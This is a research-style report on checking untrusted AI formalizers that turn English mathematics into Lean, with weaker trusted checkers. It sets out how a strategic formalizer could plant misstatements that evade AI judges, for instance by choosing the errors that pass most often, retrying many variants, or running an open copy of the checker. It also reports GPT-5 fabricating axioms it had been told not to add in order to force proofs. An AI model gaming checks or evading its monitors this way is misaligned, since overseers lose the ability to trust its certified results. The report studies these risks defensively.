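# Checking an untrusted AI formalizer with weaker checkers

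## What is being checked when an AI turns English into formal logic?

In autoformalization, an AI model translates ordinary mathematical or technical English into a formal language, whose rules are exact enough for a computer to check every step of an argument. Mathematicians use it so that machines can check their proofs, and engineers use it to state what a program must do before they prove that the program does it. Software can verify everything after the translation, but it cannot verify the translation itself in the same way, because the original is in English and may leave out part of what its author had in mind. A person or a second AI model has to read both texts and judge whether they match.

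A formal statement is *faithful* if it means what the author of the English meant. It is a *misformalization* if it satisfies the formal system's syntax and type rules but is not faithful. Judging faithfulness gets harder when the model that translates the English, the *formalizer*, is more capable than the person or model that reviews its work, the *checker*. It gets harder still when nobody can rule out that the formalizer would mistranslate on purpose. This report considers a strong formalizer that nobody has grounds to trust, paired with a weaker checker that people do trust.

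### Statements, proofs and the programs that check them

A formal statement is a claim that spells out every assumption, every kind of object and every quantifier ("for all", "there exists"). A formal proof derives the statement step by step from axioms and earlier theorems, using fixed rules. A proof assistant is a program for writing both. Lean is the most relevant one here, and its users have built a large shared library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

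Lean's kernel is a small program that checks each step of a finished proof. It rejects a wrong step whether it came from a careful mathematician or from a model trained to cheat, so people can accept proofs from sources they do not trust at all. But the kernel guarantees only that the proof establishes a particular statement. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) rightly says that Lean's acceptance is a strong sign of success when someone has fixed the statement beforehand, but that when the model also writes the statement, Lean certifies only the theorem that the model wrote.

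Lean also runs a weaker test, type-checking, which needs no proof. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) explain that it checks for correct syntax, operations applied to the right kinds of object, and valid use of the library. One rejected candidate in their illustration used a type, IrratNum, that the model had made up. A statement that passes "compiles", even if the keyword "sorry" stands in for its proof. Type-checking removes many nonsensical statements but doesn't test whether a sensible statement is the intended one.

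A solver does a related job without anyone writing a proof. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, describe how Z3, a common solver, tests whether a conclusion follows from some premises. It looks for a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If no such situation exists, the conclusion follows. Contradictory premises can never all be true together, so any conclusion passes this test. Ansari and Liza therefore tested the premises for consistency separately. They also had an AI model translate steps of human reasoning into logic, then read 50 of the translated steps that had passed the solver's test. Of these, 46 were faithful, and the other four misrepresented the sentence they came from even though the test itself was logically correct.

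### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, give a simple example using the English sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum", which is the extreme value theorem from analysis. (A compact set of real numbers is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints.) They write three Lean versions of the sentence, and all three type-check.

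| Version | Assumptions | Conclusion | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | K is compact and non-empty; f is continuous on K | There is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, with real work |
| Missing hypothesis | K is compact; f is continuous on K | The same | No, it is false when K is empty |
| Swapped quantifiers | K is compact and non-empty; f is continuous on K | For every y in K, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) | Yes, at once |

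The second version is false because the empty set is compact but contains no point that could satisfy the conclusion. Yet this version is the closest to the English sentence, which doesn't say that the set must be nonempty. Mathematicians routinely omit that condition, and the faithful version includes it. A checker who compares the texts word by word could well prefer the wrong version. A faithful translation matches what the author meant, and working that out sometimes takes expert knowledge.

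The third version swaps the order of "there is" and "for every". The faithful version requires a single x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. The swapped version allows a different x for each y, so we can prove it by choosing x = y, since f(y) ≤ f(y). This proof doesn't use the compactness of K or the continuity of f.

If all three are sent to a prover, it will get stuck on the version with the missing hypothesis, which nobody can prove, and the failure may prompt someone to recheck the statement. The swapped version can be proved, and the kernel correctly accepts it because the proof is valid and the theorem is true, but it isn't the extreme value theorem. The proving stage thus filters out misformalizations that claim too much, at least when the excess makes them false, and lets through those that claim too little. Mohammad and Sheikh call the provable kind the most likely to occur in practice,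 but their argument supports the slightly different claim that such errors are the most likely to survive.

A formal statement can also pass because its assumptions contradict each other. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a study of defects in collections of Lean problems, includes an olympiad inequality about increasing positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ, with the usual convention that the first number follows the last. The Lean version added this repeated number to the end of the increasing list and separately assumed that the last entry equals the first. No list of two or more numbers can satisfy both assumptions, so a prover can derive the inequality, or its negation, from the contradiction. *Formalization gaming* is when an unfaithful statement lets a proof succeed that a faithful one would have blocked, whether or not the model intended it.

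### Specifications and a sorting program

In software, the formal statement is usually a specification, which is a condition on a program's inputs and outputs. The proof then shows that the program meets this condition on every input. Let I be the set of input–output pairs that the specification's author would accept, and F the set that the specification admits. The specification is *sound* if it admits only behaviour the author intended (F ⊆ I), *complete* if it admits all such behaviour (I ⊆ F), and faithful if it is both. An unsound specification is too weak and can certify a wrong program, while an incomplete one rejects some correct programs.

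A faithful specification of the requirement "return the input list in sorted order" has two clauses. The output must be in non-decreasing order, and it must contain each value exactly as often as the input does. For the input [2,2,1], only [1,2,2] satisfies both clauses.

Suppose the formalizer plants a small change in the second clause, so that the output need only have the same *set* of elements as the input. Sets ignore repetition, so for the input [2,2,1] the planted specification accepts both [1,2] and [1,1,1,2]. It still accepts the right answer for every input, so it is complete, but it is unsound because it also accepts wrong ones. An engineer could write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and obtain a valid proof that the program meets this specification. If the list holds payments, the program would keep only one of any payments with the same amount.

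As with the extreme value theorem, a specification that demands too much is much easier to notice than one that demands too little, because the proof fails instead of producing a certificate. Suppose the specification kept the rearrangement clause but required each output value to be strictly larger than the one before. No output would then satisfy it for [2,2,1], so every attempt to prove a sorting program correct would fail, and someone would look for the reason.

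Three kinds of test are in common use for catching such errors before anyone relies on the certificate.

*Back-translation* turns the formal statement back into English, usually with a model that has not seen the original English. The checker then compares the two English texts and avoids most of the work of reading Lean.

*Ensemble agreement* uses several formalizations of the same English, or several judges of one formalization. The checker accepts the version they agree on. For example, Poiroux and colleagues draw many candidates from a model, discard those that do not type-check, and take a majority vote among the rest.

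*Edge-case probing* tests the formal statement on instances whose correct answers the checker already has, such as an empty list. For a theorem, the instance can be a small lemma that should or should not follow from it.

### How often formalizers get it wrong by accident

Researchers developed these tests to catch honest mistakes, which are common. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four open-source university textbooks in analysis, topology and algebra, and had several systems translate them into Lean. They counted a translation as successful if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. An agent they built on GPT-5.2, with tools for drafting, searching the library and reading Lean's error messages, produced the most translations that compiled. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but compiled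 and passed both judges for only 57.7%.

The difference of 29.5 percentage points includes errors by both the translator and the judges, so three reviewers checked all 67 outputs that compiled but failed the criterion. A majority of the reviewers confirmed 54 as mistranslations, which account for 23.8 of the 29.5 points, and found the other 13 faithful. An expert also read a sample of 70 outputs that both judges had accepted and disagreed with the judges on three. Based on these counts, roughly three in ten of the agent's compiling statements probably meant something different from the textbook's.

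The tools are part of the cause. When Zhang and colleagues switched each one on and off, Lean's error messages accounted for most of the gain in compiling outputs, but nearly half of that gain failed the check on meaning. A model that rewrites a statement until the error messages stop will sometimes change its meaning. This can happen without any motive, because the target rewards compiling.

Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. It rejected 54 compiling outputs from the two models combined, but a closer review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. Most of the rest were misjudgements by GPT-5.2, an early example of how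 a judge's rejections can become mostly false alarms once the translator is better than the judge.

The newer models may make more errors than the review's low count suggests. The review covered only rejected outputs, so it would miss any mistranslation that GPT-5.2 accepted. One of the two reviewing models, Claude Opus 5.5, also judged some of its own translations. The reviewing procedure had previously agreed well with human reviewers, but that comparison used the older agent's errors.

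People make these mistakes too, including the experts who write the reference versions. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written Lean statements in miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate exercises. Poiroux and colleagues had earlier found that 118 of 371 entries (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet were faulty. By either count, about a third of the reference statements in a widely used benchmark were wrong. *ReForm* also measured how well AI models judge whether a formal statement matches its English source. The best result was 85.8% correct, in a test where nobody was trying to deceive the judge.

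Human reviewers do not always agree about faithfulness either. In one part of the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. In one disputed case, the English stated a property of a map between groups. Lean builds that property into the map's type, so the formal version did not state it separately. Two reviewers marked the translation unfaithful and one accepted it.

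### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The most prominent case so far concerns the steps of a proof rather than the theorem statement. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and whether smooth three-dimensional motion can break down under them is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had settled the question by showing that the motion can develop a singularity in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a formalization in Lean. According to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the agents reached their result after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 more to formalize and verify it.

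Much of the public confidence in the result came from the Lean version. Scientific American reported that the certification "all but guarantees its correctness". A machine check is an attractive substitute for reading the written proof, which runs to 166 dense pages. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but struggled to learn anything from it.

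On October 6, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the written proof and the Lean code do not match. They compare the two line by line at two places. The first is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation in terms of the function F on its right-hand side. In the written proof, controlling m derivatives of the solution takes m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem takes m + 5, so it is weaker. It needs the extra derivative because the written proof sums a series whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof sums one whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power.

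The second place is estimate (10.19) on the fluid's pressure, a step towards showing that two solutions coincide. The paper bounds the pressure term using only a measure of how far apart the two velocities are within a region. The Lean bound also involves the gradient of the velocity difference, which the paper's other inequalities cannot remove. The Lean proof also works with different function spaces and avoids a theorem that the written proof cites from the literature.

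Bastounis and colleagues object to inferring "the argument in the paper is sound" from "the Lean code compiles". They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and they accept that the code proves the main theorem in its Lean form. A formalizer that starts from a correct Lean statement and a draft proof in English will revise its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, but the kernel never compares the result with the draft. If the draft has a gap, the formalizer makes more progress by finding another argument than by translating the one in the draft.

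They show this with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was certified even though the argument the user wanted formalized was wrong.

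Whether the two discrepancies are mistranslations depends on what OpenAI claimed to formalize. It described its code as formalizations of the *results presented in* the paper. If that covers only the main theorems, the code can prove them by a different route and still match the description. If it covers every lemma, the discrepancies are mistranslations, which is how Bastounis and colleagues class them. OpenAI's reply fits the first reading. The company confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, and told the press that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. Nothing in the episode suggests that the model or the company introduced the discrepancies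 intentionally.

Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team found the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking. Yet when Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which lemma or estimate to check, it described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, though they still had to verify its answer by hand.

If OpenAI is right that there are two proofs, the kernel has checked only the one in the Lean code. The 166 pages that mathematicians are trying to understand still need human referees, like any other paper.

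## What changes when the formalizer chooses its errors?

The missing hypotheses in the textbook translations and the differences between the Navier–Stokes code and the written proof arose regardless of who would review the work. A formalizer that mistranslates on purpose can choose errors that the reviewer will probably miss, so it may do more damage than an honest formalizer even if it errs far less often.

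### What each side wants, knows and sees

The formalizer chooses its errors to get a certificate that it could not get honestly. It may have written a sorting program that loses duplicate payments, and need a specification that this program meets. Or it may be unable to prove a theorem but could be rewarded, in training or by its user, for seeming to have proved it. Its misstatement must type-check, get past the checker and have a proof, and the resulting certificate must be useful to the formalizer.

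The checker tries to accept faithful statements and reject the rest. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model believed to be safe reviews the output of a stronger, untrusted model. Whoever does the checking, false alarms and missed errors have very different consequences. *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that formalizes whole mathematical documents, in which a false alarm leads to one more round of translation. If an error is missed, the system freezes the wrong statement, proves it and lets later theorems build on it, without checking it again. The paper therefore judges a check mainly by the share of unfaithful statements it catches.

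The formalizer may have no information about the checker except that someone will review its work. It may also have been told which test the reviewer uses, or which model does the judging and with what prompt. At worst, it can run a copy of the checker and try out statements in private. Existing systems already give the formalizer much information about its checker. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, trained a formalizer that calls its own faithfulness check, receives the judges' reasons for a rejection and revises the statement until it passes or runs out of attempts. Chen and colleagues rewarded their formalizer during training when its final statement compiled and an AI judge called it consistent with the English. Through such training, a model could learn which errors a judge misses without being able to describe them.

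The checker sees the English and the formal statement, but part of the statement's meaning may depend on code elsewhere. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function, clamp, that moves a number into a given interval, and another, score, that uses clamp to keep a number between 0 and 100. One theorem says that a score is never negative. If someone rewrites clamp, the theorem's meaning may change even though its text stays the same. They also found a real case in Mathlib, where a contributor changed one line above a definition. This changed how Lean interpreted the definition, whose text stayed the same, and 26 theorem statements used that definition. A line-by-line comparison of the old and new files showed no change to any of the 26. If the formalizer also writes the definitions, a checker who reads only the theorem can miss the error.

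### The same wrong statement, reached in different ways

The earlier sorting specification requires the output to have the same *set* of elements as the input, so it lets a program drop repeated payments. A model that confuses sets with lists could write it as an honest mistake. Another could write it because training rewarded finished proofs and weakening the specification was the easiest way to finish one. If a model chose the word "set" because it served the model's purpose and the model expected the reviewer to miss the problem, the error would be a *strategic misformalization*. All three cases count as formalization gaming if the specification lets a wrong program pass.

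Gaming can happen even when everyone involved is trying to be accurate. Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, discuss problems such as "Determine all pairs of integers (x, y) such that x³ + y³ = (x + y)²". A theorem has to make a claim, so a translator that doesn't know the answer may write that there is a set containing exactly the pairs that satisfy the equation. This theorem is true, and a prover can prove it by offering "the set of pairs that satisfy the equation", without solving the problem.

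A checker can't tell from the text alone whether an error was honest or strategic. The difference matters statistically because it determines how the errors that reach the checker were selected. Honest errors arise independently of the check. A strategic formalizer, whether or not one has yet appeared in practice, predicts the checker's verdict and submits the errors it expects to pass.

### What a measured error rate leaves open

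Guo and colleagues tested their check unusually carefully. Two open models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, each compare the English with the Lean statement, and the check accepts the statement only if both models say it matches the English. The team took 800 problems with formal statements they considered correct and had Gemini-2.5-Pro make small changes to each statement, such as swapping "for all" with "there exists", "and" with "or", or < with ≤. They kept changes that left the text more than 95% the same, and people confirmed that the altered statements were not equivalent to the originals. The check accepted 59.67% of the faithful statements and 5.79% of the altered ones. Either model alone accepted between 8% and 10% of the altered ones.

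The 5.79% is the mean of a(e) over those particular alterations, where a(e) is the chance that the check accepts a given error e. A strategic formalizer can choose the error with the largest a(e) among those it can use, and the mean puts only a loose limit on that largest value. If some kind of error makes up a share w of the test, the check could accept that kind at a rate of up to 5.79%/w. Gemini's instructions listed six kinds of change. If each made up a sixth of the test, the vote could accept about 35% of one kind and none of the others, and the average would still be 5.79%. For a single error among thousands, 5.79%/w is above 100%, so the check could accept that error every time without raising the average above 5.79%.

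The average also gives no information about errors that the test leaves out. The instructions required Gemini to keep any helper definitions unchanged, so the test contains no error like a rewritten clamp.

These rates can fail to carry over even when nobody is trying to beat the check. Zhang and colleagues point to work showing that judges trained on the output of older generators lose accuracy on newer ones. They also cite a method for correcting a judge's scores once its error rates are known. In its simplest form, if the two-judge vote accepts a share A of some batch, the faithful share should be

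(A − 0.0579) / (0.5967 − 0.0579).

Guo and colleagues ran the vote on the output of another formalizer, Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B, and it accepted 85.41% of the statements on one benchmark. The formula then gives an impossible 148% for the share of faithful statements, so at least one of the two acceptance rates was much higher on this batch than in the test. It was probably the rate for faithful statements, since human experts found 92% of a sample faithful. Nobody measured the rate for unfaithful statements on this batch.

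### Working the numbers

Suppose the measured rates hold for accidental errors, and a formalizer produces 1,000 statements, 200 of which are unfaithful by accident. The vote accepts about 477 of the 800 faithful statements and about 12 of the 200 unfaithful ones, so about 2.4% of the accepted statements are unfaithful.

Now suppose the formalizer chose those 200 errors so that they always pass. The vote still accepts 477 faithful statements, but it now accepts all 200 unfaithful ones too, so 29.5% of what it accepts is wrong. The check's benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

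A formalizer trying to obtain one particular certificate does not need to corrupt a fifth of its work. If it plants a single misstatement that is sure to pass among 999 statements with the ordinary error rate, the unfaithful share of accepted statements rises only from 2.4% to about 2.6%. Someone auditing a random sample of accepted statements would be unlikely to notice. The overall error rate is therefore the wrong thing to track for an adversarial formalizer, since all the harm may come from one statement.

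The formalizer may not need an error that is sure to pass. If it can write twelve different misstatements of the same requirement, each with an independent 5.79% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0579)¹², or about 51%. With fifty, it is about 95%. Independence is a convenient assumption. If the twelve share a feature that the judges tend to catch, they will mostly fail together, and the chance is below 51%. If the formalizer can tell which misstatements are most likely to pass, it needs fewer tries.

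Ordinary revision can have a similar effect, even when nobody has asked the formalizer to fool a checker. Hirtz and colleagues had a formalizer revise its drafts for up to five rounds. When it revised only to fix compiler errors, their own judge passed 74.7% of its statements and an outside judge passed 75.0%. When it also revised in response to their judge's criticism, that judge passed 93.7% and the outside judge 77.3%. Most of the 19-point gain on their judge did not show up on the outside judge, where the pass rate rose by about two points. The outside judge makes mistakes too, and it passes a statement only if all four of its verdicts are favourable, so it may have missed some real improvements.

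On a benchmark of combinatorics problems, Guo and colleagues' check accepted a larger share of statements than human experts did, probably because the judges are bad at combinatorics rather than because of the same effect. The check accepted 65.38% of the statements from the formalizer that had revised against it, while the experts accepted only 49% of a sample. But there was also a gap for the Goedel formalizer, which never had access to the check. The check accepted 36.25% of its statements, and the experts accepted 22%.

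### How good are the judges?

Chen and colleagues reported the 85.8% accuracy for the best AI judge on ConsistencyCheck, their 2025 benchmark, which is the standard one. It has 859 pairs of English and Lean statements, of which experts labelled 570 faithful and 289 unfaithful. Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, rejecting faithful statements and accepting unfaithful ones, but the second kind is the one that matters against a strategic formalizer. The figures marked "about" in this table are rough estimates of how often each judge accepts an unfaithful statement, calculated from the published precision and recall.

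| Judge | Test | Accuracy | Unfaithful statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | ConsistencyCheck | 85.8% | about 35% |
| GPT-5 | ConsistencyCheck | 82.5% | about 20% |
| QwQ-32B | ConsistencyCheck | 77.9% | about 60% |
| Judge built by Hirtz and colleagues | ConsistencyCheck | 85.7% | about 24% |
| The same judge | ProofNetVerif (3,752 pairs) | 88.8% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 300 ConsistencyCheck pairs, original labels | 88.3% | 18% |
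| The same judge | The same 300 pairs, stricter labels | 75.0% | 36% |

Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most accurate of the 2025 judges, but it accepted more unfaithful statements than GPT-5. It scored well mainly because it accepted 96.9% of the faithful statements, and it also accepted more than a third of the unfaithful ones. QwQ-32B, one of the judges in the two-judge vote, accepted only 8.3% of the altered statements in that test, compared with about 60% here. Part of this gap comes from a stricter setup in that test, since QwQ-32B also accepted fewer faithful statements there (67.6% against 95.4%). An error rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt on a particular set of errors, and it means little when quoted for the model alone.

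The newer results in the table, both from September 2026, show little progress on this benchmark. Neither team tried the strongest models of 2026 as judges, so the results may understate what is now possible. The results also depend on how the pairs are labeled. Zhao and colleagues rechecked their 300 pairs under a stricter rule, which allows a formal statement to differ from the text only in ways a reader can resolve at a glance. They moved 56 statements from consistent to inconsistent. A plain AI judge then caught 63.6% of the unfaithful statements, down from 82.0%, even though its instructions already included roughly the stricter standard.

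That drop overstates the danger somewhat, because 36 of the 56 relabelled statements are equivalent to the text once someone supplies an argument. Another 12 depend on a reading or an assumption that the text doesn't state, and the remaining eight are not equivalent to it. In one of these eight, the English says that two permutations move no element in common, but the Lean version says that each element is moved by exactly one of them. This contradicts another hypothesis, so anyone could prove the theorem from the contradiction. The expert annotators who wrote the reference labels had marked the statement consistent, and a strategic formalizer would look for errors like this that they miss.

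Results are also worse on test items chosen for difficulty. Hirtz and colleagues collected 45 drafts, 25 of which compiled but contained subtle mathematical flaws. Across all 45 drafts, their judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 71.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% and 88.8% accuracy on the two public benchmarks. The sample is small and also includes other kinds of hard cases. But Hirtz and colleagues weren't choosing drafts that this judge would get wrong, as a strategic formalizer would.

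Some published figures are too favorable for a more ordinary reason. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reports how often an AI judge agrees with human annotators, and discloses that the team finalized the judge's prompt after measuring this agreement. The prompt may therefore work better on those examples than on new ones.

### Why planting an error may be hard

The discussion so far has assumed that the formalizer knows which errors the checker will miss, but in practice it may not. A formalizer that is better at mathematics than the model checking it isn't necessarily good at predicting that model's verdicts, and a human reviewer's verdicts may be even harder to predict.

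An error that passes also helps the formalizer only if the misstatement can be proved and the proof certifies something the formalizer wants certified. Dropping "non-empty" from the extreme value theorem might well get past a reviewer, but the resulting statement is false, so nobody can prove it. If only three of the twelve misstatements in the earlier calculation meet both conditions, the chance that at least one passes falls from 51% to about 16%.

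Then there is the risk of exposure. Suppose the formalizer submits one misstatement after another, each with an independent chance p of passing, and that people investigate each rejected one with probability d and would recognize what they found. The chance that one passes before anyone catches the formalizer is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With p at 5.79%, the formalizer's chance is 38% if people investigate one rejection in ten and 86% if they investigate one in a hundred. If they investigate every rejection, the formalizer effectively gets one try, and its chance is 5.79%.

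Currently, d is probably close to zero. In the honest batch of 1,000 statements, the vote rejects about 323 faithful statements and 188 unfaithful ones, so most rejections are false alarms, and a failed attempt at deception would look like any other rejection. The systems built by Guo and colleagues and Hirtz and colleagues also don't treat a rejection as a reason for suspicion. They return the draft to the formalizer with an explanation of why the judge rejected it, which helps a dishonest formalizer at least as much as an honest one.

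The two figures differ because they rest on different assumptions. The 29.5% figure holds only if, for every statement the formalizer wants to corrupt, some provable and useful misstatement would pass and the formalizer can find it without giving itself away. The 2.4% figure holds only if the formalizer's errors are no more likely to pass than those in the test set. People who run the checks can influence how much feedback the formalizer gets and how many rejections they investigate. They have less control over whether a stronger model can predict a weaker one's verdicts. A formalizer that can run the checker itself doesn't need to predict them, and both judges in the two-judge vote are open models that anyone can download.

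## Have AI models misformalized to their own advantage?

Only a few experiments bear on whether an AI model has ever mistranslated because the mistake helped it. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) ran the most direct one in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, using short logic problems. In each problem, a model reads a few premises and a conclusion in English and has to say whether the conclusion follows from the premises (True), conflicts with them (False) or does neither (Uncertain). The model writes the premises in Lean as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation.

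One worked example in the prompts has two premises, that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the conclusion that the cat is nice. A faithful translation has one axiom for each premise, and the proof combines the two. A cheating translation would add "the cat is nice" as a third axiom. Lean's kernel would accept a proof from that axiom whatever the premises were, so cheating is much easier here than in mathematics that builds on a shared library.

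GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each attempted 303 problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Kim and colleagues ran every condition three times. When a model's code didn't compile, it received Lean's error messages and could revise the code, up to three attempts in total.

In the baseline condition, the model chose its own answer. In the directed condition, Kim and colleagues told it which answer to prove, once True and once False for every problem, but allowed it to report failure instead. The nudged condition added a hint that "a straightforward literal translation" of the premises might not be enough, and left out the worked example in which a model reports failure. In all three, the model wrote the translation and the proof in one pass. In the two-stage condition, it first translated the problem without proving anything, then received its translation with instructions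 to add a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem.

Kim and colleagues looked for three warning signs: a valid proof of the wrong answer, proofs of both True and False for the same problem, and a translation that changed between the two stages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged whether the flagged translations were faithful. The table gives the number of wrong True or False answers on FOLIO.

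| Condition | What the model had to do | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Choose an answer and prove it | 21 of 609 | 20 of 609 |
| Directed | Prove a given answer or report failure | 40 of 1,218 | 38 of 1,218 |
| Nudged | The same, with the hint | 59 of 1,218 | 40 of 1,218 |
| Two-stage | Translate, then prove without changing the translation | 111 of 609 | 72 of 609 |

### Translating and proving in one pass

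A faithful formalizer should fail when told to prove a wrong answer. In 816 of the 1,218 directed attempts, the requested answer was wrong according to FOLIO's labels. GPT-5 produced a proof in 40 of these (4.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 in 38 (4.7%). The nudge raised GPT-5's rate to 7.2% and barely changed DeepSeek-R1's. In the great majority of cases, both models reported failure or produced nothing that compiled.

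Even these figures are higher than the real amount of cheating, because some of FOLIO's questions and labels are bad. A faithful translation with a valid proof should give the right answer, so a wrong answer means the translation, the question or the label is bad. In one story, the premises are contradictory: James works in the lab, and he doesn't. A model can therefore prove either answer from a faithful translation. In another story, Beijing is in northern China, yet the label for "Beijing is in southern China" is Uncertain.

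Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, classified the translation as faithful in 95 of 124 wrong answers from the one-pass conditions. FOLIO's faults probably explain some of the 95, but the judge may have missed mistranslations in others. Among the 29 translations classified as unfaithful, the most common error (11 cases) was adding general knowledge that the premises don't contain. Only two assumed the conclusion outright. The nudge may have had some effect, since 17 of the 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition came from unfaithful translations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two.

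Proofs of both True and False for the same problem were also rarer than they first appeared. They occurred for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and condition. After Kim and colleagues removed eight faulty problems, only four cases remained, all from GPT-5 under the nudge. On Multi-LogiEval they found 3 to 11 such problems, which they traced partly to ambiguous or badly posed questions and partly to unfaithful translations.

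Kim and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of systematic gaming when a model does everything in one pass. That is fair for the conditions they tested, but those conditions didn't reward a finished proof, and the instructions always gave the model an honest alternative to finishing one. Their warning signs also don't cover bad translations that lead to the right answer. For example, a model that guesses the answer correctly, can't prove it and assumes the conclusion would not normally be flagged. They did check a sample of correct answers for this, using the same judge.

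The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also missed errors. One problem asks about "a design by Max". DeepSeek-R1 translated this with a predicate called Adores, so the formal conclusion was about a design Max likes instead of one he made. The model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before it answers, mentions this reading and arrives at Uncertain. It then answered True, when the correct answer was False. The judge missed the substitution, even though the wrong word appears in the Lean code. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six missed errors and some false alarms. All 50 came from flagged cases, so this check doesn't measure how many unfaithful translations went unflagged.

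### Translating first and proving afterwards

The two-stage condition produced far more wrong answers, and the two models made their errors in different places. GPT-5 added axioms during the second stage in 107 of its 909 attempts, despite being told not to change the axioms. DeepSeek-R1 changed its axioms only twice. A checker can find such additions by comparing the two versions of the Lean code, without judging any English.

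Kim and colleagues set aside two cases with faulty problems and had the judge classify the other 105. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17, GPT-5 added common knowledge, and in 13 it made something up. In 12, the new axiom contradicted the others, so anything could be proved.

GPT-5 seems to have fabricated axioms when an honest proof failed. Of the 88 problems affected, 73 had a fabricated axiom in some runs but not in others. On those problems, the runs with a fabrication averaged 2.06 attempts in the second stage, and the other runs averaged 1.31. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have encouraged fabrication. If the first translation leaves out a link that the proof needs, the model can't go back and fix the translation, so it has to give up or break the rule.

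At least 38 of GPT-5's 111 wrong answers on FOLIO had a cause other than fabricated axioms, because it fabricated axioms in only 73 attempts there. The models' first-stage translations varied between runs. For example, one run translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and another translated it as a claim about everyone. A change like that can alter what is provable, even without any cheating.

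Kim and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's errors occurred mainly in the first stage, where it mistranslated premises. The resulting code was consistent across stages, so comparing them did not reveal these errors. They don't give a count of the mistranslations, and their judge misses some, so they could hardly have produced a reliable count with it.

### Case 177

The two models handled one FOLIO problem, Case 177, quite differently. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. To connect the two, a proof needs a rule that whoever wins the most medals in the place where an event is held wins the most medals at that event. The premises don't contain this rule, but people supply it without noticing.

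GPT-5 translated the premise as a claim about a place and the conclusion as a claim about an event. It couldn't derive the conclusion from the premise, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom, although adding the missing rule would have been enough. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but GPT-5 reported Uncertain and acknowledged in its final answer that the axiom wasn't legitimate.

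DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model wrote in its reasoning trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial", and it adopted the reading. The proof took a single step. DeepSeek-R1 answered True, which was correct, and the judge didn't detect the changed premise.

The trace shows that the model recognized how the reading would affect the proof, which a mistranslation usually doesn't reveal. It is weaker evidence that the model chose the reading for that reason. The passages that Kim and colleagues quote don't suggest that the model was considering a reviewer. The reading is also natural, since people who say that a country won the most medals in Tokyo usually mean at the Tokyo Games. Kim and colleagues class the translation as unfaithful because it drops the actual premise and hides the step from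 place to event, but a person could have translated it this way in good faith. It is a plausible case of formalization gaming, which requires no intent, but there isn't enough evidence here to call it strategic misformalization.

GPT-5's fabrications aren't good evidence of deception either. A model trying to deceive a reviewer would have little reason to put a fabrication in the one part of the code it had been told not to change, or to disown the result afterwards as GPT-5 did in Case 177.

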